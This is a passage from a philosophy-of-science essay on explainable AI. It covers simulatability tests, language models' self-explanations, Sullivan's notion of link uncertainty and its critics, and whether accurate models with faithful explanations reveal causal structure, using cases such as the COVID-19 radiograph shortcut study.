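Other recent work finds that the effect depends heavily on the person. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human resources managers interpreted the output of a system that recommends job candidates. Managers who knew a lot about AI were helped by information about which factors had influenced a recommendation. Detailed information about the model's criteria lowered managers' scores regardless of how much they knew about AI, much as the eight weights had in the apartment experiments.

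Reviews reach mixed conclusions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance overall, although the size of the effect seems to vary with the explanation, the task and the person's expertise. Performance often means making good decisions with a model's help, which a person can do without understanding the model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies which found that results on understanding, trust and performance are often inconsistent. The evidence supports little more than the claim that some explanations help some people predict some models.

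### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people feel they know how a bicycle or a zipper works until they have to explain it in detail. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002, after finding that participants' confidence fell sharply when they tried to produce an explanation. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in explainable AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which summarizes both studies, people who had read understandable explanations felt they understood a model's behaviour but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. The refused applicant could easily make the same mistake with an attribution, which looks precise even when the applicant lacks the baseline needed to use it.

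Even if people overestimate how well they understand a model, their feeling of understanding could still be useful evidence. A bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight still shows who is heavier. Similarly, if people who felt they understood more usually did understand more, researchers could correct for the exaggeration.

Hase and Bansal checked for such a relationship by asking students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. For movie reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be a small relationship or none. Students also gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations did not measurably improve their predictions. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings matched their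 performance only when the explanations were fully correct. Outside an experiment, people usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they don't know when to trust their feeling of understanding.

People can also underestimate how well they understand a model. *Better Together?* (2024) cites a study in which dense explanations of a model's inner workings improved people's scores on tests of understanding but lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The paper attributes this to people judging their understanding relative to the information in front of them. Someone seeing eight weights for the first time learns more about the model but also sees more that they don't understand.

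Researchers therefore can't treat a feeling of understanding as evidence that people understand a model unless they have independently shown that the two go together, but many still do. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which found that much of the literature evaluates explanations by asking users how satisfied they are. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that studies have used to measure understanding, many of which ask people whether they understand. One study asked participants which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis. This question has a correct answer, but if the explanation lists the factors, participants can answer just by reading the list.

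The mistake can be costly, because explanations sometimes lead people to rely more on a model whether or not it is right.

### Explanations that language models write about themselves

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether readers can use a language model's explanations of its own answers to predict its answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it answered that it isn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it misled readers about how the model would answer.

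For each explanation, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions and asked people whether the explanation implied an answer. They dropped the questions for which it did not. An explanation's *precision* is the share of the remaining questions for which the reader's inference matches the model's answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o(x')\bigr]$$

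Here $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, *h*(*x′*) is the answer the reader infers and *o*(*x′*) is the model's answer. The researchers also measured *generality*, or how varied the remaining questions are. An explanation that mentions only bacon in Morocco might be precise, but it would cover much less than one about religious food rules.

Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning, where guessing would be right about half the time. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because the study had no comparison group without them. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were about as difficult, a reader who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would have matched the model almost as often.

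In one check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. This suggests that the explanations influenced what readers expected. The experiment doesn't show how much better those expectations were than the ones they would have had without the explanations.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it was. Plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01 to 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not help them predict its answers.

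Hong and Roth (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* by having people predict a model's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations improved people's accuracy, but the benefit varied with how the researchers altered the questions, for instance by replacing a car with a sports car or "all birds" with "some birds". A measured benefit therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of questions. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their percentages may not hold for current ones.

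Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use other models in their place. Hong and Roth had language models make the same predictions. Explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted well without them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) goes further and trains a second network, with the same architecture as the first, to predict the first network's outputs from its explanations.

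Using language models in place of human readers is convenient, but it changes what the test measures. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that language models can make their predictions without using the explanations. A network that resembles the one it has to predict might also succeed for reasons that no person shares. Its success may show that an explanation contains useful information, but only an experiment with people can show that people can use it.

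### What a correct prediction can hide

In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used. They may have learned a different rule that happened to give the right answers. Similarly, somebody who studies the lender's decisions might conclude that it approves everyone whose income is at least four times their debt.

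| Income | Debt | Lender's decision | Prediction by the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | loan | loan |
| 44 | 11 | loan | loan |
| 38 | 12 | refusal | refusal |
| 30 | 9 | refusal | refusal |
| 60 | 18 | refusal | refusal |
| 44 | 12 | loan | refusal |
| 16 | 2 | refusal | loan |

This person would get full marks on a test using only the first five applicants, although one of the five is over the debt limit. Only the last two applicants expose the mistake. Kim's precaution against luck would not help, because the person isn't guessing and would answer variations of the same questions just as consistently.

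The participants might instead have learned the real pattern but lacked words for it, like the expert in Lipton's example who can operate a machine but cannot describe how it works. An experimenter could tell which explanation is right by asking people what rule they think the model follows, then testing them on cases where that rule and the model disagree. Someone who follows the wrong rule will get these cases wrong, while someone who has learned the pattern but described it badly will get them right. Each person would need different questions, which may be why experimenters usually give everybody the same test.

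Tests can also miss understanding that people have. The students in Hase and Bansal's study could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues let participants consult earlier examples, so their test depended less on memory.

A more serious gap is that a person may understand something the test doesn't cover. Learning that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" is important, but it might hardly improve anyone's predictions for posts from the original collection. Similarly, a test that varies only income and debt doesn't measure whether an applicant has learned that the lender ignores postcodes.

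The usual version of counterfactual simulation also doesn't test whether people can work out how to change a model's output, which is the ability refused loan applicants need most. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who proposed testing simulatability in 2017, suggested asking people to edit an input themselves to change the output. Hase and Bansal instead asked people to predict the effect of a given edit, because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers. A person could predict these effects well without being able to work out how to get the loan.

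*Conversational Explanations* (2025) describes a test of how well people assess models. Participants see three image classifiers that make identical decisions on five pictures but give different explanations, and must choose the classifier that is most accurate on other pictures. But the researchers selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations, so a participant who always chose the most sensible-looking explanation would do well. That strategy would have failed with GPT-4's answer about Casablanca, which also looked sensible.

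Finally, the questions have to matter to somebody. Hase and Bansal's program generated altered movie reviews automatically, and one of them praised a film as "vibrant with devoid events". They defend such inputs because the model will respond to them in some way, and they wanted to cover all of its possible behaviour. This makes sense for an engineer looking for faults, but questions about changes an applicant could actually make, such as paying off part of the debt or taking the job in the next town, would be more useful to the applicant. Chen and colleagues accept a version of this point for language models, and think that the people who use and develop a model should decide which altered questions count.

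## Link uncertainty between a model and the world

Someone could pass every test of whether they understand the lender's model and still not know why people default on loans, because such tests cover the model's outputs, not borrowers. But scientists who train neural networks often want to understand the target phenomenon, such as why people get ill. Sullivan argued in 2022 that they can do this even with a model that nobody understands. She thinks the main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the dependencies in a model to those in its target phenomenon.

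Suppose the lender trains a network on its records of 200 past borrowers. Of the 100 with large debts, 29 defaulted, compared with 11 of the 100 with small debts. The network will correctly predict more defaults among people with large debts, but the cause could be irregular work rather than debt, if irregular work leads people to borrow more and to miss payments. The table shows how irregular work alone could produce exactly these numbers.

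| Borrowers | With irregular work (35% default) | With regular work (5% default) | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with large debts | 80, of whom 28 default | 20, of whom 1 defaults | 29 |
| 100 with small debts | 20, of whom 7 default | 80, of whom 4 default | 11 |

A charity that paid off all the large debts would have prevented about 18 defaults if debt was the cause, and none if irregular work was. If the lender never recorded what kind of work people did, even someone who knew all the network's weights couldn't tell the charity which result to expect.

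In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that this problem is typical where modern machine learning does best, on data with many variables that only indirectly measure what scientists care about. Many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships in such data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that someone has discovered a mechanism.

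### Two ways to compute a factorial

Sullivan begins with programs that compute factorials, a case where hidden workings do no harm. The factorial of a whole number is the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to it, so the factorial of 4 is 24. A recursive program computes the factorial of 4 from the factorial of 3, which it computes from the factorial of 2, and it starts multiplying only after it reaches 1. An iterative program keeps a running product, which goes from 1 to 2 to 6 to 24.

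The difference matters to a programmer who wants to check progress halfway through, which only the iterative version allows. But a climate scientist whose model needs factorials doesn't have to know which version it uses. Sullivan calls this an *implementation black box*, meaning that a person knows what a step in a program does but not how. One such box can contain others. A programmer who has written out the steps for a factorial usually leaves the computer's method of multiplying hidden, and engineers rely on this to divide up their work.

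She makes an exception for models about which people know only the inputs and outputs. A machine that turns 3 into 6 and 4 into 24 might compute factorials, or it might multiply each number by the two numbers below it (4 × 3 × 2 = 24). The two rules give different results for 5 (120 and 60), but somebody who has seen only the first two results can't tell which rule the machine follows. If they know what factorials are and learn that the machine computes them, its opacity no longer prevents understanding, even if nobody has looked inside.

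### From coins to cities

Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation shows that people need evidence linking a model to the world, as well as a model they can follow. Its board ends up segregated even though each coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays even when five of them are of the other kind.

The result doesn't depend on the programming language, or on whether someone uses a computer or a Go board. Following each coin's moves wouldn't improve anyone's understanding of segregation either. But the model would be useless to someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, because they wouldn't know that the coins move according to a preference.

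To learn about cities from the model, people have to interpret the coins as residents of different races, the empty squares as vacant houses, and the rule as a mild preference about neighbours. The model then provides a *how-possibly explanation*, which identifies a way segregation could come about, in this case without institutional racism. A *how-actually explanation* identifies what did cause it. For that, Sullivan requires evidence that preferences about neighbours influence where people move and that no other cause overrides them. She mentions limited evidence from studies W. A. V. Clark published in 1991 and 1992.

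Suppose these studies had instead found that institutional racism caused all actual segregation. Schelling's model would have been just as easy to follow, but it would not have explained segregation in any real city. Seeing exactly how a model works is therefore not enough for understanding the phenomenon it represents. Sullivan also needs to show that it is not necessary, and she uses neural networks to argue this.

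### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan argues that people know more about a trained network than just its inputs and outputs. Its developers choose the data, the number of layers and the method for correcting errors, and they check the results on new cases. They can also use saliency maps to find roughly which parts of an input matter. She thinks this knowledge is enough for a network to explain something about the world if the link between the two is good. To support this, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

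In 2016, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York presented Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records. According to Sullivan, they trained it on more than 700,000 patients and tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 patients. The test patients had at least ten records from 1980 to 2013 and received a new diagnosis in 2014. Sullivan reports a 15% improvement in accuracy and notes that the network predicted schizophrenia well, though doctors find it hard to predict.

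The network shows that a single model can predict many diseases from records, but not why anyone gets them. It also had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, which should have been easy. The researchers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so often at routine check-ups that the frequency of tests didn't distinguish the patients who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. She sees the patterns it finds as hypotheses that researchers could investigate with clinical trials, long-term studies or further statistical models.

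The second network, from 2017, identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. Dermatologists know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and it is the main reason they examine one more closely. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors and patients understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mostly on photographs of white skin, which makes it unreliable for other people. She treats this as a limit on whom the understanding covers, as is common in medicine, though it also raises ethical questions.

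In the third case, from 2018, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used photographs of white Americans from dating websites to infer whether people were gay or straight. Given five pictures of each person, the network would correctly tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time when shown one of each, and 83% of the time for women. These figures are not the percentage of all men or women it would label correctly.

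Labelling people one at a time gives much worse results when few of them are gay. Suppose 60 of 1,000 men are gay, and the network correctly labels 80% of them but mislabels 15% of the straight men, rates roughly consistent with a score of 0.91. It would label 189 men as gay, 48 correctly and 141 wrongly.

Wang and Kosinski took their results to support a theory that sexual orientation depends on hormone exposure before birth, which would also affect facial features. Sullivan objects that the link is extremely weak. Wang and Kosinski noted that many of the cues were cultural, such as grooming and poses in profile pictures. These cues have nothing to do with hormones. The study also treated orientation as fixed and binary, and assumed that openly gay people on dating websites are typical of all gay people. Other evidence counts against the theory or its connection with faces. Some critics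 Sullivan cites doubted that the study established even a how-possibly explanation.

The comparison strongly supports the claim that the link matters, but it is much weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are opaque. People might understand more with each of them if they were less opaque.

The melanoma case even suggests that they would. Sullivan says the network could detect new visual patterns associated with cancer, and that investigating these would lead to further understanding. But researchers have to identify a new pattern before they can investigate it, and dermatologists' existing knowledge of moles doesn't help with this because the pattern is new.

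### Which details can stay hidden

Räz and Beisbart object that a network is not much like a program for factorials. Anyone who uses such a program knows which function it computes and could check the result with pen and paper, but nobody knows in this way which function a network computes. The developers of the melanoma network want it to classify every mole correctly, but they have no short recipe for doing so. The network's actual rule is too complicated for anyone to state.

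Florian Boge's distinction between two dimensions of opacity makes this objection more precise. One dimension concerns *how* a model produces its results. People often can't follow this in conventional computer simulations either. The other concerns *what* a model has learned about its target phenomenon. In a weather simulation, a scientist has usually decided that a certain variable stands for air pressure, whereas nobody has assigned meanings to the variables inside a network. The factorial example shows that the first kind of opacity can be harmless, but it doesn't involve the second kind.

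Michael Tamir and Elay Shech raised a related problem in 2022. They agree that some details of a model matter as little as the colour of the ink on a map, but argue that others are more like the connections the map shows between places, and changing those would make the map wrong.

Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, replies that whether a detail is relevant depends on what somebody wants to understand. Even the programming language could matter to an engineer who studies why models fail in use, since some languages rule out errors that others allow. She accepts that for people who want to understand the world, the features a network relies on matter more, because knowing them helps people decide what evidence to look for. She also agrees with Tamir and Shech that if several explanation methods identify the same features, people need to know less about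 how the network makes its estimates.

This concedes a good deal to Räz and Beisbart, although Sullivan's reply doesn't mention them. One of her own examples shows why she has to concede it. Researchers trained a network that predicted very accurately which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. The correlation was real, but it existed because hospitals already had special treatment plans for these patients. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to treat could have withheld the care that kept them alive. The mistake lies in the link between the model and the world, as Sullivan would expect. But nobody would know to check that link without first finding out how the network rates patients with asthma.

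They can do this without looking inside the network, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the two predictions, just as the applicant tested figures on the lender's website. Räz and Beisbart therefore seem right that people need some understanding of a network to explain the world with it, and Sullivan seems right that they can often do without understanding its inner workings. The two sides disagree least about cases like this, where the important feature is an entry on a form. They disagree more about image classifiers, because a person who doesn't know which pattern of pixels a network has picked up doesn't know what to change in the image.

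Räz and Beisbart also hope that a better theory of why networks do well on new cases would help rule out networks that rely on accidental patterns. This part of their objection is less convincing. A mathematical guarantee that the pneumonia network makes few errors on similar patients could be true even if the network predicts a low risk for people with asthma, because similar patients would receive the same treatment.

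How researchers can reduce link uncertainty depends on the field. In *Link Uncertainty and ML*, Sullivan mentions traditional empirical research, better methods for labelling data, and checking whether results hold up when the distribution of the data changes. The pneumonia network might have failed the last check if researchers had tried it on patients from a hospital without a special plan for asthma. But such a hospital could be hard to find, and researchers would look for one only if they already suspected that asthma was important.

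### Whether the network contains an explanation

Beisbart later asked what it would take for a person to understand why something happens by learning about it from a network. One of his examples is a group of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to predict four weather variables across the globe. Almost no knowledge of meteorology went into the networks, yet their predictions were only slightly worse than those of a leading European forecasting model.

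Beisbart writes out a network's prediction, for example that tomorrow will be hot, as an argument: today's weather has certain features, tomorrow's weather depends on these features in the way the network calculates, and so tomorrow will be hot. The second premise may be true. But to count as an explanation, the argument must also include something like a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, and people who have only trained and used the network can't tell whether it does. Somebody with a conventional simulation is better placed, because its programmers started from the equations that govern moving fluids.

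A scientist might have good reason to believe that a network contains the right explanation without knowing what the explanation is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is. This trust is useful, but a person who has it can't find the party without Berta. Likewise, the scientist can't reason with the explanation and can only run the network again.

Researchers have sometimes found a real explanation in a network. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained one on observations of the solar system and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The result was still an achievement, since the network had to work out the forces among many bodies at once, but it doesn't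 show that a network trained without such knowledge will contain an explanation.

He adds that a network must use the right variables for its predictions, not just contain them. The language model that represented the word "Spanish" but wrote Spanish without relying on that representation shows that a network can do one without the other. Beisbart's requirements are stricter than Sullivan's, mainly because he starts from a stricter idea of what it means for a network to provide understanding. He accepts that scientists can use networks to infer information that contributes to an explanation, and thinks this is what the more optimistic authors have had in mind.

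### Whether a model must represent the world

In their 2022 chapter, Tamir and Shech suggest that machine learning models help people understand the relationships among features in the data. They consider it inappropriate to also expect a causal explanation of why a feature is predictive. On this view, the lender's network could help someone understand that people with large debts default more often, but not why.

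Sullivan replies that this makes the model itself the thing people understand, whereas scientists use relationships in data to understand something else. She thinks a model *induces* an explanation, an idea she developed with Insa Lawler. The network might suggest that debt causes defaults, which other evidence would then have to confirm. Both sides agree that the network alone can't establish the cause, but they disagree about whether reaching a causal explanation with its help counts as gaining understanding from the model.

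Tamir and Shech also argue that some networks fail to represent their targets. For example, the melanoma network's developers shrank its photographs to 299 by 299 pixels, so the data differ from the original pictures and from moles on skin. Many philosophers have thought that a model has to resemble its target to represent it. If they are right, such changes could prevent people from using the model to understand its target.

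In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan proposes two solutions. One is to drop the requirement that a model resemble its target. She adopts James Nguyen's account, on which a model represents a target if people can use it to draw true conclusions about the target, given the right key for translating facts about the model into claims about the target. For example, a photograph of Barack Obama with its colours inverted looks much less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both.

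On the board in Schelling's model, mild preferences always lead to segregation. Nguyen's key translates this result into the weaker claim that a real city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. Sullivan thinks the melanoma network could work similarly if people translated it in two steps. An explanation method would first show which visible features led the network to classify a mole as a melanoma. A person would then conclude that these features may indicate melanoma in real patients. The individual numbers inside the network don't have to stand for anything, so Sullivan can accept Boge's view that many of them are ambiguous or meaningless.

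Sullivan's other response is that a model's idealizations can help people understand a phenomenon without representing it at all. She then asks whether a network's idealizations succeed or fail, and says she can't yet give a full account of what counts as failure. For instance, the simplest networks treat all their inputs as independent. This is an idealization if inputs such as age and blood pressure affect each other, but not if the inputs are independent.

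Nguyen's account makes representation easy, perhaps too easy, because the key can supply most of the information. A page of random numbers would represent the weather if somebody had a list matching each number to a temperature. People already know the key to the photograph of Obama, which is the same for every picture, but they have to discover a network's key using explanation methods that may themselves be misleading.

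Freeborn describes a related difficulty, which is that what networks learn often doesn't match the natural variables of the target. A network might predict defaults from a mixture of debt, age and postcode that economists have no name for. Sullivan admits that people may not know the right key for a given network, and that this may be where opacity becomes a problem. If so, her argument about representation answers one objection to opaque models but brings back the disagreement with Räz and Beisbart.

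### Tide tables instead of checkerboards

In her later paper, Sullivan treats networks as working like toy models such as Schelling's. She knows that networks are complex, but she compares the two because both are full of idealizations and mostly provide how-possibly explanations until further evidence is available.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions this analogy and argues that Sullivan generally overstates how much such models explain. Jensen prefers to compare them with *phenomenological models*, which describe regularities in what people observe without giving the mechanism behind them. For example, a table can predict high tide from past records without any reference to gravity. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also make this comparison, and argue that people build machine learning models mostly without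 regard to the theories of the science concerned.

Jensen uses the term *mechanism uncertainty* when people don't know which causal mechanisms underlie the dependencies that a phenomenological model has found. On Jensen's account, link uncertainty is the wrong name for this problem because the model already has an empirical basis.

Schelling had a mechanism but no evidence that it operated in any city, whereas the lender has evidence from 200 borrowers but no mechanism. The lender's network doesn't even provide a how-possibly explanation of default, as Schelling's model does for segregation, because it doesn't describe how debt might lead someone to miss a payment. Deep Patient has the same weakness. Räz and Beisbart point out that showing how one model can predict many diseases is different from showing how people could get them.

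Sullivan could answer that her definition already covers mechanisms, since she asks for evidence about causes as well as other dependencies. Mechanism uncertainty would then be one form of link uncertainty, and the disagreement would be partly about words. But Jensen's term is a better guide for research in some cases. The network trained on dating photographs found a real connection between pictures and what people wrote in their profiles. More photographs from the same websites would only confirm it. To learn anything about the origins of sexual orientation, researchers would have to ask what produced that connection, and the answer seems to include grooming and habits of posing.

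Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" fits better when the connection between a model and the world is in doubt, as it is when the melanoma network is applied to darker skin. In that case, researchers should establish that the pattern exists before looking for a mechanism.

### What does the explaining once the link is secure

Sullivan considers the worry that once researchers find out which mechanism is at work, their evidence might provide all the understanding, leaving the model with nothing to add. Sullivan replies that even then, Schelling's model still explains why a population with certain preferences is likely to become segregated.

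Her reply works well for Schelling's model. A survey could establish that residents would move only if fewer than 30% of their neighbours were like them. Most people who read this result would probably expect mixed neighbourhoods, since it shows that residents are fairly tolerant. They need the model to see that such mild preferences can divide a whole city, so the explanation requires both the survey and the model.

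Sullivan thinks the same is true of Deep Patient, but this is less clear. Suppose the network draws attention to a drug that many patients took before they developed diabetes, and a clinical trial then shows that the drug causes the disease. A doctor could explain a patient's illness by describing the trial and the drug's effect on the body, without mentioning the network. The network would have suggested the idea, but it wouldn't be part of the explanation. It could still contribute if it correctly calculated how the drug combines with age and other illnesses to affect one patient's risk, because the doctor could then use it to answer questions that the trial leaves open.

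Beisbart discusses a model that contributes more, a random forest studied by Knüsel and Baumberger (2020). It combines many decision trees and was trained on monthly global temperatures and on changes in the energy entering the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming only when researchers included the energy changes due to human emissions. If the model is accurate, this is evidence that emissions caused at least part of the warming. Nobody can rerun the last century without emissions, so the model provides a comparison that observation can't. But its users have to trust its results for conditions that never occurred, and they need support from physics to do so.

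Sullivan allows that all models may be temporary tools that scientists discard once they know enough. She says this would not affect her main point, because people would still have gained their understanding without learning more about the model's inner workings. That is a fair reply about opacity, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model explains anything. One test is whether people who keep the external evidence but lose the model can still answer the same what-if questions about the phenomenon. Without Schelling's model, they could no longer say what would happen to a city if its residents became slightly more tolerant. But someone who had learned from a trial that debt causes defaults would not need the lender's network to tell the charity whether to pay off people's debts.

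## Why an accurate model and a faithful explanation are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that improving the network and the explanation of it would not solve the charity's problem. On their account, even if the network predicted defaults as well as anyone could, and an explanation showed exactly how it used debt, the charity still couldn't tell whether to pay the debts off.

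They write *f* for the phenomenon, *h* for a model that approximates it, and *g* for an explanation that approximates the model:

$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$$

Reliability concerns how *h* relates to outcomes, and faithfulness concerns how *g* relates to *h*. Neither involves the phenomenon's *structure*, by which Oh and Jin mean its causes and mechanisms and how its outcomes would change under other conditions. They agree with reliabilists that a good record can justify believing a prediction, but they deny that an accurate model and a faithful explanation together justify a claim about structure. A more detailed explanation, such as an account of a network's circuits, doesn't help either, because it still describes only the network.

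They support this with three cases, starting with the one that researchers can catch most easily.

### Networks that learned where the images came from

In 2020, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks to find out what they relied on, and reported the results in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They deliberately copied a flaw in the earlier training data by taking all 408 positive radiographs from an online collection of images from scientific publications and websites, and all 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

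Given one positive and one negative radiograph it hadn't seen before, a network scored the positive one higher 99% of the time when both came from the same sources as its training data. With radiographs from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, this fell to 76%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the network lost about half its advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish radiographs and tested on the others fell even further, from over 99% to 70%, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

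DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

Saliency maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the *laterality markers*, which label the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the two sources.

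To check whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped those of one positive and one negative radiograph. The network's score for the negative patient, converted to a probability of COVID-19, rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive patient's fell only from above 99.99% to just under 99%. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive patient's score as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative patient's score as much. This test covers one pair of images, but together with the maps and the drop at new hospitals, it is strong evidence that the networks used irrelevant clues.

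The saliency maps helped the researchers find the markers. But a map highlights a marker in the same way it highlights a diseased lung. Oh and Jin point out that the researchers could tell the two apart only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

### A confound that more testing cannot expose

The markers stopped predicting the diagnosis at new hospitals, but other irrelevant clues might still have predicted it. DeGrave and colleagues found that positive and negative patients were positioned differently, and that this difference was similar in both collections. Some of the accuracy that remained in Spain may therefore have come from positioning. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much positioning contributed to the networks' accuracy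 in Spain.

Oh and Jin imagine a more extreme version, in which the patient's position goes together with the disease in every population that anyone can test. One network bases its predictions on the lungs and another on the patient's position. They make the same predictions for every available patient, so they are equally accurate. Testing at another hospital would reveal the mistake, as it did with the markers, only if position and disease didn't go together there.

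One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show whether the model responds to the disease or to the positioning, but no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create one by editing an image, or find a ward where staff position every patient the same way. Both require knowledge of the disease or the ward that the accuracy figures don't contain.

In this case, a faithful explanation has an advantage over more testing because it would show that one of the networks relies on positioning, which any radiologist knows is not a sign of infection. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want explanations of medical models before hospitals use them. Oh and Jin's argument is more troubling when nobody has comparable knowledge, for instance when a network predicts a disease from a pattern that no one has studied. Scientists most hope to learn something from the network in such cases.

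### A perfect predictor with the wrong mechanism

In the last case, the model agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input and uses no irrelevant clues. For example, suppose a scientist finds an unfamiliar machine that adds on a clock with 59 hours. The machine uses the Clock algorithm, which turns a hand twice, but she can see only its answers. She trains a network to predict them, and the network happens to learn the Pizza algorithm, which finds midpoints.

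A scientist's network gets every sum right. A colleague gives her a perfectly faithful account of its circuits, and she concludes that the network works with midpoints. She is wrong, and checking more of its answers will never reveal the mistake. Another scientist reasons the same way, but his network happens to learn the Clock algorithm. His conclusion is correct, though his evidence is no better than hers. Oh and Jin would say that he is right by luck, like the person in a Gettier case, and so doesn't know how the network works.

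They claim more than they need to when they say that evidence that would be equally good if a belief were false cannot justify the belief when it is true. A positive medical test looks the same in a healthy person as in a sick one, but it can still be a good reason to think someone is ill, because sick people test positive more often. Perfect accuracy gives no reason to think a network has the right mechanism rather than the wrong one, because it is equally certain in both cases. If networks that predicted other machines had usually shared those machines' mechanisms, that would be a reason to think this network does too, but it would come from studying the other machines.

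The case also matters less to people who only want to know what will happen if they change something. Suppose the lender's network were right even about borrowers whose debts the charity had paid off. The charity could then use it to decide whom to help without knowing how debt leads to default. Oh and Jin count such what-if facts as part of a phenomenon's structure, so a network that got all of them right would capture that part, even if its mechanism were wrong. But the lender's records contain no borrowers whose debts a charity paid off, so someone would have to pay off some borrowers' debts to test whether the network is right about such cases.

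### What an explained model entitles scientists to claim

Oh and Jin use *strong reading* for the view that a reliable model with a faithful explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works. On the *weak reading*, it suggests how the phenomenon might work, which is the role Sullivan gives to how-possibly explanations. Oh and Jin reject the strong reading whenever the model and its explanation are the only evidence, and they leave open what further evidence would be enough.

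They accept the weak reading on one condition. An explanation becomes a serious hypothesis about the world only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or can be tested on the phenomenon itself. The last option makes the condition very easy to meet. For example, a hospital could test whether printing a different marker on radiographs prevents infection, though nobody would think the test worthwhile. In practice, scientists rely heavily on what they already know to decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

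Building knowledge of causes into the model may not solve this problem. For example, engineers could force a network to estimate how cloudy the lungs are and then diagnose COVID-19 from this estimate alone. A faithful explanation of the network would then seem to describe the disease as well, but Oh and Jin reply that it would only reveal structure the engineers had assumed when they designed the network. The design also fixes only the main steps, so the network can still estimate cloudiness in a way that has no counterpart in the disease.

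Oh and Jin concede that a network forced through the right steps can't rely on positioning instead of disease. They concede too much unless somebody checks the steps, because the network might estimate cloudiness partly from the laterality markers.

Researchers can also use outside knowledge when they choose data. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative radiographs. This would make it much harder for a network to use differences between hospitals as a shortcut.

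Oh and Jin are right that assumptions don't become discoveries by passing through a network. But an assumption about causes can let people learn something from the data that they did not assume. Whether it does depends on the question they ask, and statistical questions take the fewest assumptions to answer.

### Reading statistics from a network

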